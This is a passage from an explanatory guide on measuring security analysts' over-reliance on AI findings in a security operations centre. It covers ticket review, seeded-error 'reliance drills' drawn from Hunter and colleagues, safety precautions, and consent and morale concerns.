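It is easier to measure something that can be checked on every ticket, such as whether the analyst cited a record that the AI's report did not supply. A second reviewer could read the full tickets and count how often this happened. If the share rose from 30% to 60%, about 42 tickets from before training and 42 from after would usually be enough to detect the change. This is an indirect measure, because an analyst can attach a record without thinking about it. The reviewer should therefore count only records that bear on the verdict.

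### Reliance drills

A reliance drill tests people by giving them wrong AI output during their ordinary work without telling them. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose the method in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* and compare it to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails. They explain how to run the drills but do not report a trial, so it's unknown whether drills reduce over-reliance.

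The organisers first decide what error to introduce. It must not be too obvious, but following it must be worse than what the person would have done alone. Somebody can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to give a convincing wrong answer. The organisers then assess the risks, run the drill, check for harm and help people who accepted the error. Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a simple warning, followed by a course if the problem continues. If many people fail, they suggest changing the workflow, for example by adding fail-safes.

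Airport security offers a precedent. Some X-ray systems insert a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag and afterwards tell the screener that the threat was fictional. This gives screeners immediate feedback and lets the airport estimate how many threats they miss. A screener who overlooks an inserted threat hasn't let anything dangerous through, because the threat was never in the bag.

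Hunter and colleagues suggest altering an AI's real output, which is riskier because in a SOC it could mean telling an analyst that a real attack is harmless. It would be safer to adapt the airport method by adding an invented alert with a wrong verdict and leaving every real finding alone. The organisers also have to plant matching log entries, or an analyst who checks properly will find nothing and may reasonably close the case.

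In Hunter and colleagues' example, a person passes a drill only by reporting every mistake. This is harsh when a drill contains several, since an analyst who catches 90% of mistakes would fail about 41% of drills with five. Someone who reports every alert would also pass, so drills also need some invented alerts with correct verdicts. Adding up results across the team and over time is fairer.

### Errors that seldom occur

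Repeated experiments on visual search have shown that people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A baggage screener who has seen a hundred harmless bags expects the next one to be harmless, and an analyst who has checked a hundred correct AI findings could easily come to expect another correct one. Investigating an alert differs from scanning an image, so the size of the effect in a SOC is unknown.

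Some increase in the share of attacks missed is reasonable when attacks are rarer. Suppose a reviewer can tell attacks from harmless emails as well as the phishing trial's control group, and counts a missed attack as ten times worse than a false alarm. To keep total harm lowest, the reviewer should accept missing about 9% of attacks when one case in five is an attack, 42% when one in twenty is, and 85% when one in a hundred is. Catching more would add enough false alarms to outweigh the benefit.

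Tests with many errors, like the three-hour exercise, therefore overstate how well staff do at work. Drills can include seeded errors only rarely. If each analyst handles 100 AI findings a week and receives one seeded error every two weeks, only about one finding in 200 is a drill.

At that rate, fifteen analysts would encounter 195 seeded errors in six months. With the same correlation of 0.2, a measured miss rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show whether the SOC has a serious problem, but a small improvement would take years to confirm. The drills also make wrong findings slightly more common, which may keep staff more alert, so the result may not apply to a SOC that has stopped running them.

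### Keeping drills safe

Hunter and colleagues say that organisers need to be confident they can end a drill before it causes serious harm. They advise more caution where work is urgent or decisions are irreversible, and rule out live drills in settings such as the control of nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, a SOC that protects industrial equipment should use a cyber range for any case where the response could stop a machine.

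For ordinary office systems, these precautions would cover the main risks:

- A named controller knows about every seeded alert, watches it live and can end the drill at once.
- The alert concerns a dummy computer or account, so isolating it interrupts nobody's work.
- The software blocks any response that would affect a real system, and the controller stops messages to customers, regulators or the police.
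- The controller ends the drill after a fixed time, such as 30 minutes, even if nobody has opened the alert.
- Drills stop during a real incident or a staff shortage, and any shift lead can suspend them without giving a reason.
- The organisers remove the invented records afterwards, so that nobody trains a model on them or mistakes them for evidence in a later case.

Drills also take analysts' time, which can delay their response to a real alert. Before starting a drill, the controller should check that the alert queue is short enough for the delay not to matter.

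### Consent and the risk of distrust

Staff can't be told about each drill in advance, but they can agree to the programme. The SOC should explain that it will sometimes add wrong findings, roughly how often, what it will record and who will see the results. Rules on monitoring employees differ between countries, so the SOC should consult a lawyer and staff representatives first. People who object could take the same cases as an announced test. The announcement will make them more alert, so the SOC should report their results separately.

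Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills may make employees anxious, because somebody could trick them at any moment. Staff might also switch to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor, or rely too little on the AI they have. The researchers recommend a debrief after each drill and continued attention to morale.

The objection is stronger in security than in many other jobs. Analysts depend on accurate records, and a manager who plants false ones gives them a reason to doubt the next strange log entry. An analyst who suspects that a real attack is a drill may respond too late. A SOC can reduce this danger, but not remove it, by requiring staff to treat every alert as real and having the controller reveal each drill as soon as the analyst has made a decision.

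The drill is meant to make staff doubt the AI's output to some degree, provided that they still accept correct findings. Distrust of the employer, however, has no benefit and could make analysts hide their mistakes. The SOC can watch for too much doubt of the AI by tracking how often analysts reject correct seeded findings. It can watch for distrust of the employer with an anonymous survey and by counting the real errors that staff report voluntarily. If rejections of correct findings rise or voluntary reports fall, the SOC should pause the drills and use announced tests instead.

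A small SOC could reasonably begin with announced tests and blind review of closed cases, since neither deceives anyone. Drills would make sense later if staff do well on the tests but reviewers still find closed tickets that nobody seems to have checked.
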